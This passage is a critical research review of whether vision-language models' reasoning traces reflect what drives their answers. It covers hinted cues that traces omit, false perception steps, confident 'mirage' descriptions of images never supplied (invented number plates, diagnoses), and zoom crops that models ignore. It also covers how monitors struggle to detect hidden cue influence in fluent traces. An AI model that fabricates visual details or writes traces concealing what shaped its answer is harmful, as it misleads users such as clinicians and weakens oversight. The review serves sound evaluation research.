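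The transfers also can't establish that the model was aware of the cue or that this state caused the original answer, since they involve a separate computation. A more informative experiment would look for information about the mark itself at earlier positions, then remove it to see whether the model returns to the correct answer.

### What silence can mean

The model may have been unable to report a mark that shifted its answer. A simple check is to show the model the marked image and ask what marks it can see. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't do this, and say they therefore can't tell whether the model failed to perceive a cue or perceived it and left it out of its reasoning. This is less ambiguous for text cues, because a model that can read a question can normally repeat a sentence from it.

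A trace can also carry the influence of a cue without naming it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this in text models with a method that separates two routes from the cue to the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with a hint and $c_h$ the trace written with the hint present, which doesn't mention it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

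$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

The first adds the hint and keeps the old trace. The second removes the hint but keeps the trace it led to. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three of the smaller models tested, on all three datasets. The traces therefore helped to produce the answer, even though they didn't mention the professor, and weren't just justifications added after the model had settled on it.

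Zaman and Srivastava describe such traces as incomplete but argue that this doesn't make them unfaithful. Barez and colleagues include completeness in their definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every computation. The disagreement is partly about how to define faithfulness. Both sides accept that the trace omitted something that changed the answer, so under either definition a reader is missing part of the reason the model chose that option.

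Sampling more traces sometimes reveals a cue that a single trace omits. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention it was almost 90% for Gemma-3-4b but below 50% for the two small Llama models. For metadata and black-square hints, more samples made little difference in these three models. But a user normally sees only one trace, so a mention in another sample doesn't help much.

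The labels in this study should be treated with caution. The judge model agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When mentions are rare, a judge can reach high agreement mostly by answering "not mentioned". Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

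### Chest X-rays

These tests all use questions where a wrong answer is harmless. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to questions about chest X-rays. They altered the text or the image and scored six models' explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution, and whether their tone conveyed a suitable level of confidence.

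Moll and colleagues checked the automatic scores against ratings from four radiologists. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. All three values fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists. That is reassuring for attribution, but for confidence it mostly means that some of the radiologists barely agreed with each other either. Moll and colleagues advise caution with the confidence score.

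Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%, although some of the open-source models were just as accurate. Their fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did, and a model that acknowledged a cue didn't necessarily base its explanation on the X-ray. A clinician who chose between these models by accuracy alone could pick one whose explanations almost never disclose what influenced them.

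### When nobody knows the cue

Researchers running a planted-cue test know what to look for, but someone monitoring a model in ordinary use does not. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured the difference this makes by giving the same traces to another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, with two versions of a question. In one, they told it that the prompt might have contained a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the answer rested mainly on the text or on the image. The geometry problem was entirely in the image, so the hint was the only informative text, and an answer that followed it should have counted as based on text.

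The second question worked better for traces from Qwen2.5-VL. These traces rarely mentioned the hint, but they were short and often contradicted the picture, which revealed the hint's influence. For Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a newer model trained to reason at length, the monitor did better when it was told about the hint. The traces mentioned the hint more often, but they also made it part of a long, coherent argument that looked like a reading of the diagram. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B on the second question, so a weak monitor probably isn't the main reason for the difficulty.

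The two groups of models differ in generation as well as training, so reasoning training may not be the only cause. But the result suggests that a more articulate trace can be harder to check. If the cue is unknown, the monitor has to compare the trace's claims about the image with the image itself.

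## Do the visual statements in the reasoning come from the image?

Uppaal and colleagues automated the comparison between a trace's statements and the image. A judge, which is another vision-language model, first writes a description of the image. It then splits the trace into sentences, labels each one as a perception step or a reasoning step, and decides whether each perception step matches the image. The result is

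$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{perception steps that don't match the image}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

Suppose a photo shows a black cat on a sofa, and the trace reads: "There is a cat on the sofa. The cat is black. A dog is next to it. So there are two animals." One of the three perception steps is false, so the rate is 33%. The last sentence is also false, but it doesn't count because it is a reasoning step.

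Uppaal and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters, all of which other teams had trained to reason, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Model | Benchmark | Unfaithful perception rate | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
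| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |

On MMVP, the most accurate model made the most false statements and the least accurate made the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the table shows that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its statements are true.

False statements also can't explain most of the wrong answers on MMVP. In a sample of ThinkLite-VL's traces from MMEvalPro, people counted just over three perception steps per trace. If its MMVP traces are similar, a false-statement rate of 8.4% means that at most 28% of them contain a false statement, yet 65% of the answers were wrong. For the remaining wrong answers, the model must have drawn a bad inference or left out an important detail, or the judge missed an error.

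### How reliable are the judges?

To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 300 traces by hand. They measured each judge's agreement with these labels using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly. Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge they chose, scored 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of false ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored similarly, at 0.94 and 0.66, but the older LLaVA-NeXT reached only 0.54 and 0.45.

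These figures compare counts per trace, so a judge and a person who each found one false statement in a trace would agree perfectly even if they had flagged different sentences. The score of 0.69 therefore supports an average rate better than it supports the label on any one sentence. The human raters also knew what the study was trying to measure.

A model judge can appear to agree much better with another model than with people. When Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find false steps, it scored 97.8% on a measure that combines the share of false steps it found with the share of its reports that were right. But the labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, and models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Detectors that used ThinkLite-VL's internal states scored at most 25.4% against the same labels, though they had little training data.

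A judge model that misreads the image will also misjudge statements about it. *SpatialChain* (2026) reduces this problem by giving its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image and the relations between them. The judge scores whether the reasoning fits the graph separately from whether the answer is correct. This method requires an accurate scene graph for every image, and ordinary photos don't come with one.

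Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* that a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough either. A reliable judge should keep its verdict when only the presentation changes and revise it when a change to the scene alters the correct outcome. They test this with scenes from a simple simulated grid world, where the correct verdict is always known. Some judges had substantial trouble grounding their judgments in the image, so a judge can share the weakness it is supposed to detect.

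### True statements that the model didn't need

Even a perfect judge would establish only whether a statement is true. If a photo shows a yellow banana, a model could write "The banana is yellow" because it detected the colour in the photo or because bananas are usually yellow. The judge would give the sentence the same label in both cases.

A statement that comes from the image can still have no effect on the answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a banana is ripe, and it is already likely to answer "yes" because most photographed bananas are ripe. It may describe the colour correctly and then give the answer it would have given anyway. A researcher could test this by recolouring the banana green. If the trace now describes the banana as green and the answer is still "yes", the description came from the image but didn't determine the answer.

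In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, Rahman et al. (2026) define faithful behaviour using three checks. They check each step against the image, track how the model's stated beliefs develop, and test whether its behaviour changes when the visual evidence does. They argue that no single check is enough. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models often attend to the right visual evidence but fail to use it in their reasoning.

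### Finding small differences

General knowledge is less useful when the task is to compare two nearly identical pictures. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 such pairs for *SPD-Faith Bench* by recolouring, removing or moving objects in real photos, and people checked the results. Some pairs have one difference and others have two to five.

For pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked each model whether the images were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself on 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones, and GPT-4o on 5.0% and 22.8%. They conclude that models guess or rely on prior expectations when a difference is hard to see.

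That fits the proprietary models, but seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less on hard pairs than on easy ones. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, had a contradiction rate of 32.5% on easy pairs and 12.5% on hard ones. A model that misses a difference can consistently answer that the images are the same, so a low contradiction rate doesn't mean it can detect the difference.

For pairs with several differences, the researchers measured how often a model noticed any difference at all, and how well its reasoning matched the actual changes. They call the gap between these scores "seeing but lying". The table also includes the share of changed object categories that the model named:

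| Model | Noticed any difference | Changed categories named | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5% | 57.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8% | 31.0% | 29.5% |

The low reasoning scores behind this gap may mostly reflect differences that the models missed, not differences that they saw and misreported, so "lying" is probably the wrong word for most of it. Noticing that something has changed is much easier than identifying up to five changes. In all 12 models tested, the reasoning score was within 13 points of the share of changed categories that the model named.

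### Does attention to the image fade?

Lv and colleagues used attention maps to distinguish two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model gives almost no attention to the changed region and seems to guess. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly, for instance by naming the wrong colour. They interpret the second as a made-up explanation that overrides what the model saw. But an attention head can attend to an object without passing on its colour, so the model may never have had the correct information.

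To explain the blindness, they tracked attention in Qwen2.5-VL. In early layers, the system prompt took up a large share of attention, and the share on visual tokens then declined steadily as the model wrote its reasoning trace. Some decline is almost inevitable, because attention weights sum to one and each new token takes a share. If attention were spread evenly over 1,000 visual tokens and 200 text tokens, the image would get 83% of it. After 800 more tokens of reasoning, with attention still evenly spread, the image would get 50%. The decline would show that the model is neglecting the image only if it were steeper than this or hurt the answers.

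They also compared the model's internal states when it contradicted itself and when it didn't. In the contradictory cases, the states for the two questions diverged more in late layers. The networks that process each position separately also changed the states more in these cases, while the effect of attention was similar in both groups. These differences are correlated with the contradictions but may not cause them. A repair method that strengthens attention to the image and weakens those networks raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%. Since the method also changes how the model chooses its words, the gain doesn't show which internal difference mattered.

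### Descriptions of images that don't exist

A more drastic test is to leave out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and sent them to models without any image. They use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that was never supplied.

GPT-5 judged the responses, and every response that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With an added instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

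The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind. The prompts said an image was attached, but none was. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported normal findings. Models noticed a missing image more often in the companies' own apps than through the developer interface, but this difference disappeared when the prompt falsely said an image was attached.

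These results show that a detailed visual description isn't evidence that the model received an image. Asadi and colleagues report no noticeable difference between reasoning written with an image and reasoning written without one, and they give examples. They don't report a blind test of whether people could tell the two apart.

### How much accuracy is left after chance?

Models can also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and found that, without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The prompts required the models to choose an answer, so the test doesn't show whether they would normally decline.

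The ratio overstates how much the models can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the others, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

If $a_0$ is the accuracy without images and $a_1$ the accuracy with them, the corrected share is

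$$\frac{k_0}{k_1} = \frac{a_0 - c}{a_1 - c}$$

With four options, $c$ is 25%. A model that scores 60% with images and 45% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy before the correction, but only 20/35, or 57%, after it. Without the correction, a model that scores 50% with images and at chance without them would appear to keep half of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to correct some of their own results. MMMU-Pro has four options per question and MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, has five:

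| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

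The correction assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer, which is only roughly true. Even so, the models seem able to do without the images a third to two-thirds of what they could do with them. That is a serious problem for these benchmarks, though smaller than the headline figure suggests.

The last row also contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. Its gain also exceeded its accuracy without images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. The counts behind these figures may come from a different run than the one the claim is based on.

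Chance also affects the method that Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning benchmarks, which removes every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. If three models guessed among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule with five models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. The rule flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from pure guessing. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions that weren't yes/no. The second figure is better evidence that the text gives answers away, because lucky guesses are much less likely on those questions.

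### What the questions give away

How much a model can do without images varies enormously between benchmarks. The five models in Ahmed and colleagues' test included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their average accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA (writing in photos) | 9% | 84% |
| Chest radiographs | 31% | 67% |
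| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 41% | 43% |

On documents and signs, the models clearly relied on the images. The gains in the last two rows may be small partly because the test kept answers short, which could have cut off the reasoning. When Asadi and colleagues let their models reason at length, images raised accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM by 17 to 40 points. GPT-5.5 also contributed little to Ahmed and colleagues' averages, because it returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images.

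Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can do well on a benchmark of questions about X-rays using only the text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's training set. On the held-out test set, it outperformed all the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, which it could not see, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

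Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions earlier. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain patterns that give away many answers. It isn't evidence that the small model understands chest X-rays better than radiologists, who hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. It also doesn't show that the large models used those patterns, because the researchers didn't train them on the benchmark either.

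### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without the images. In one condition, they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and the reason for it. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. Telling the model to guess should have made little difference if it was already just guessing.

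They suggest that the model works in two different ways. When it behaves as if an image were present, it may pick up patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when deliberately guessing. If so, the usual way of finding questions answerable without images, asking a model to guess, misses some of them.

The practical point holds for GPT-5.1, but the explanation needs more support. The prompt that mentions the missing image also asks for a guess and a reason, while the other prompt does not. A model told to guess might put in less effort, or use the same patterns with less confidence. Testing several wordings on more models would help separate these possibilities. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the internal mechanism.

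### Why answer at all?

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation based on training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct answers. If $Q$, $I$ and $A$ are the question, image and answer, then the best possible model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best possible model overall by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, I)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the answer. When the question nearly determines the answer, this difference is close to zero, so training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Standard training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

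One of their experiments supports the second part. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images raised its rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45% to 96%. But the fine-tuning also taught it to give very short answers, and instructing the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 90%. Much of the increase may therefore come from the short answers, which leave no room to mention the problem with the image.

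### Newer models with blank and wrong images

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Instead of leaving out the image, they supplied a black one, a wrong one from the same field or a wrong one from a different field. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, and the published rates count mirages as a share of all inputs, so they can't exceed 75%. As a share of the inputs with a blank or wrong image, they are:

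| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | nearly 100% | 79% |

The second prompt instructed the model to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and also to answer the question. The first three models usually identified a problem with the image when asked, but with an ordinary prompt they mostly answered without mentioning it. An answer that doesn't mention the problem therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to detect it. Llama-3.2-11B often failed to identify the problem even when asked.

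The figures for the ordinary prompt are probably too high. GPT-4o mini judged responses only by whether they expressed uncertainty, much as in Asadi and colleagues' test. Ahmed and colleagues compared this kind of judge with human labels on 420 responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and versions they had trained. The judge found 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of the ones it flagged. It often counted a response as a mirage even when the response noted that the image was unrelated. It did better with blank images, so it may overcount less when there is no image at all.

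Ahmed and colleagues' own judge also receives a caption of the image given to the model. By this measure, ten open models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images, compared with 70% to 98% by the older measure. Even these rates may be too high, because people agreed with the new judge on only 60% of the mirages it reported. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 74% of blank images, but on only 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of those from other fields.

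### Does the model ignore the image when it has one?

A model's ability to write a convincing visual description without an image doesn't show that it ignores the image when it has one, though it might. A person who knows Paris can describe the Eiffel Tower with their eyes closed and still notice if a photo shows it painted green. As with edited traces, the model may have more than one way to reach the answer, so removing the image shows only that the model can manage without it. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

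In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while an image was present, looking for a difference between responses that used the image and responses that didn't. To get examples of each, they labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said that it couldn't answer or was uncertain because it couldn't see one. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

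To keep the topic from giving away the label, they had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where both labels occurred among the versions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the internal state, on these pairs. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the text of the responses alone. Guessing would be right half the time:

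| Model | Benchmark | Probe | Text alone | Probe on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA-MM | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA-MM | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

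The last column comes from a probe that uses the difference between the states with and without the image. Its high accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because the probe may just be detecting the comparison that produced the label. The labels depend on whether the two responses are alike, and the states come from a pass over the conversation, including the response. If one response describes an X-ray and the other says that no image is available, the states will differ.

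The ordinary probe avoids this problem, and it clearly beat the text classifier on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. On some of the other benchmarks, its margin was only one to three points, on test sets of at most 100 examples. But even a perfect probe would only predict the labels, and the labels don't establish whether the model used the image. If a chest X-ray is normal and the model's answer is "normal" both with and without it, the response counts as mirage-like, even if the model used the X-ray when it was provided. The researchers also tried two other labelling schemes and kept the one that gave the probes higher accuracy.

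They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly all the mirage-like responses were to questions that seem to require the image, compared with only about half on the other two benchmarks. But accuracy didn't improve when they trained probes only on the questions from those two benchmarks that seem to require the image. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and describe their results as correlational.

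A more direct test would pair a question with an image that contradicts the answer suggested by the question's text, as with the three-legged peacock. If the trace and the answer both follow the image, the model must have used it. If they follow the text, either the model didn't encode the relevant detail or its prior expectations overrode that detail. Activation patching at the visual tokens could help distinguish these two cases.

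## When a model crops or zooms into an image, does it use what it sees?

A model that crops or zooms into an image while reasoning leaves a record of which parts it selected. The model may already have its answer before it receives the enlarged image, so this record isn't necessarily better evidence of visual grounding than a description in words. Several studies have tested whether models use the crops by swapping or withholding them, and the results differ sharply between models.

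### Three routes to an answer

Suppose a large street photo shows a small dog on a balcony, and a model is asked what colour the dog's collar is. The model writes some reasoning, then requests a crop by giving the coordinates of a box around the dog. It receives an enlarged crop in which the dog takes up more visual tokens than in the full photo, so the collar should be easier to make out. The model continues reasoning and either answers or requests another crop, up to a fixed number of calls.

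If the model zooms in on a collar and answers "red", it may have got the color from the crop or from the original photo, which stays in the input throughout. The request itself may also have had an effect. After writing that it will zoom in on the red collar, the model may be more likely to answer "red" whatever the tool returns. The crop explains the answer only if its content made a difference, which researchers can test by changing the crop and keeping the request the same.

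### Corrupting the text or the crops

Zujing Liu and colleagues did this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use a zoom tool. They measured the visual effect (the change in accuracy when only the crops change) by moving and resizing each crop box so that it barely overlapped the original. To measure the textual effect, they kept the crops the same and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning.

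They used V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photos, and HR-Bench 8K, which has even larger images. The effects in percentage points were:

| Model | Benchmark | Textual effect | Visual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

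On V*, the wrong crops reduced DeepEyes's correct answers by a net two and Pixel-Reasoner's by three. None of the four visual effects is statistically clear. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, also had little effect on V*.

The two columns are hard to compare because the inserted mistake supports a particular wrong option, while a misplaced crop usually shows something irrelevant. A crop in which the collar had been recoloured blue would be a closer match for the textual change. The text also stays fixed when the crop is changed, so if it already says that the collar is red, the model can repeat this whatever the crop shows. The visual effect therefore measures what the crop adds to text the model has already written, and can miss any influence the crop had on that text.

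Liu and colleagues also assessed whether the crops contained the right information. Relevance is the share of cases in which GPT-4o judges that the crops support the model's answer. Sufficiency is the share in which GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops and their coordinates alone. On V*, the results were:

| Model | Relevance | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 59.4% | 89.0% |
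| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 41.0% | 87.4% |

On at least 30% of the questions, DeepEyes answered correctly even though GPT-4o judged its crops insufficient. The problem was worst for questions about the relative position of two objects, where sufficiency was 19.4%. DeepEyes usually requests a single crop covering less than 1% of the photo, which often can't contain both objects.

People who labelled the same V* cases agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time, although they found more of Pixel-Reasoner's crops relevant (37.2%) than GPT-4o did. Neither score shows whether the model used the crops, because a model can ignore a sufficient crop or combine an insufficient one with information from the original photo.

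### Replacing every crop

A model that receives a wrong crop in ordinary use can notice the mistake and try again. To keep that possible, Zhiheng Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced the crops while the model was still reasoning. Each time the model requested a region, it received a region of the same shape from a random place in the same photo. They also ran each model with a prompt that offered no tools, so that it had to answer from the original photo.

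The results on V* for six open models, each allowed up to 12 calls, were:

| Model | No tools | Correct crops | Wrong crops | Reached the call limit with wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
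| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did equally well with correct crops, wrong crops and no tools. Thyme's result looks similar but is much weaker evidence, because the model made only 0.1 tool calls per question on V*, so the researchers had few crops to replace.

The last three models were strongly affected. Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points, but this overstates how much information it normally gets from its crops. When a crop didn't match its request, it often tried again, and its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1. It reached the limit in most runs, and runs that ended without an answer were counted as wrong.

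To remove this effect, the researchers repeated the test and told each model to answer as soon as it reached the limit. Accuracy rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. Mini-o3 was still 51.2 points below its score with correct crops. Wang and colleagues conclude that the wrong crops deprived the models of useful evidence, but they allow that other reactions may have contributed.

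These other reactions probably explain most of the remaining drop. The original photo was still available, and Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with that photo alone, so losing the evidence in the crops should lower its score by only about 5 or 6 points. A score of 36.6% suggests that a long series of irrelevant crops misled or distracted it. Both Qwen3-VL models also scored lower with wrong crops and a forced answer than with no tools. So these models respond to what the tool returns, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much correct crops help them.

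Results also depend on the kind of wrong image the tool returns. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black rectangles, about twice its score with random crops. In one run, when asked what a glove was made of, it apologised for a technical problem with the image and worked out "rubber" from the original photo. DeepEyes, which received random noise for the same question, had already written that rubber is common for such gloves. After receiving the noise, it described the glove's "smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber". Of the two traces, only Qwen3-VL-8B's accurately describes what the tool returned.

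### The effect of a single crop

Replacing all the crops changes everything the model does afterwards. To isolate one crop, Wang and colleagues stopped the model at a given point, added the marker that introduces an answer, and read the probability of each option. They summarised these probabilities as a gap:

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

The gap is 1 if the model is certain of the correct option and −1 if it is certain of a wrong one. They measured it before a call, after the crop that the model had requested, and after a random crop of the same shape. Visual Evidence Gain is the improvement with the requested crop minus the improvement with the random one:

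$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

The request is identical in both cases, so any effect it has on its own cancels out. For DeepEyes on V*, the average gap rose by 0.412 with the requested crop and by 0.359 with a random one:

$$0.412 - 0.359 = 0.053$$

About 87% of the improvement therefore occurred even when the crop showed the wrong place. The averages for the three models that the researchers examined this way were:

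| Model | Rise with requested crop | Rise with random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have similar averages but behave differently. Four-fifths of DeepEyes's calls had almost no effect (a VEG within 0.01 of zero). About a third of Mini-o3's calls changed the gap by more than 0.1, and some of these changes were harmful. Mini-o3's later calls were less useful than its first ones.

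Qwen3-VL-8B benefited from a crop mainly when it was unsure. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. In the other 36%, the average VEG was 0.55. Those calls contribute 0.198 (0.36 × 0.55) to the model's overall average VEG, which is essentially all of it.

VEG measures only how far a crop moves the model towards the correct option when the model is forced to answer at a given point. It doesn't show what the model would have written if it had continued, and it misses crops that change how the model chooses among the weaker options.

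### Which calls improve the score?

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort complete runs into four groups. The first group contains runs without any call. The second, "calling without looking", contains runs in which the gap was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. Of the remaining runs, those that reached the call limit or kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95 are "looking without planning", and the others are "calibrated".

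The shares on V* are below. The last two columns give the change in accuracy from having tools, in points, and how much of it came from calibrated runs:

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Change with tools | From calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
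| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

They call this "the illusion of visual tool-use" because a higher overall score makes the tool look generally useful, even though the benefit comes from a minority of runs. The pattern also held on HR-Bench 4K for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B.

This result follows partly from the definitions. A run counts as calibrated only if some crop moved the model towards the correct option, so one would expect these runs to gain accuracy. The shares are still informative because they show how rarely this happened for DeepEyes.

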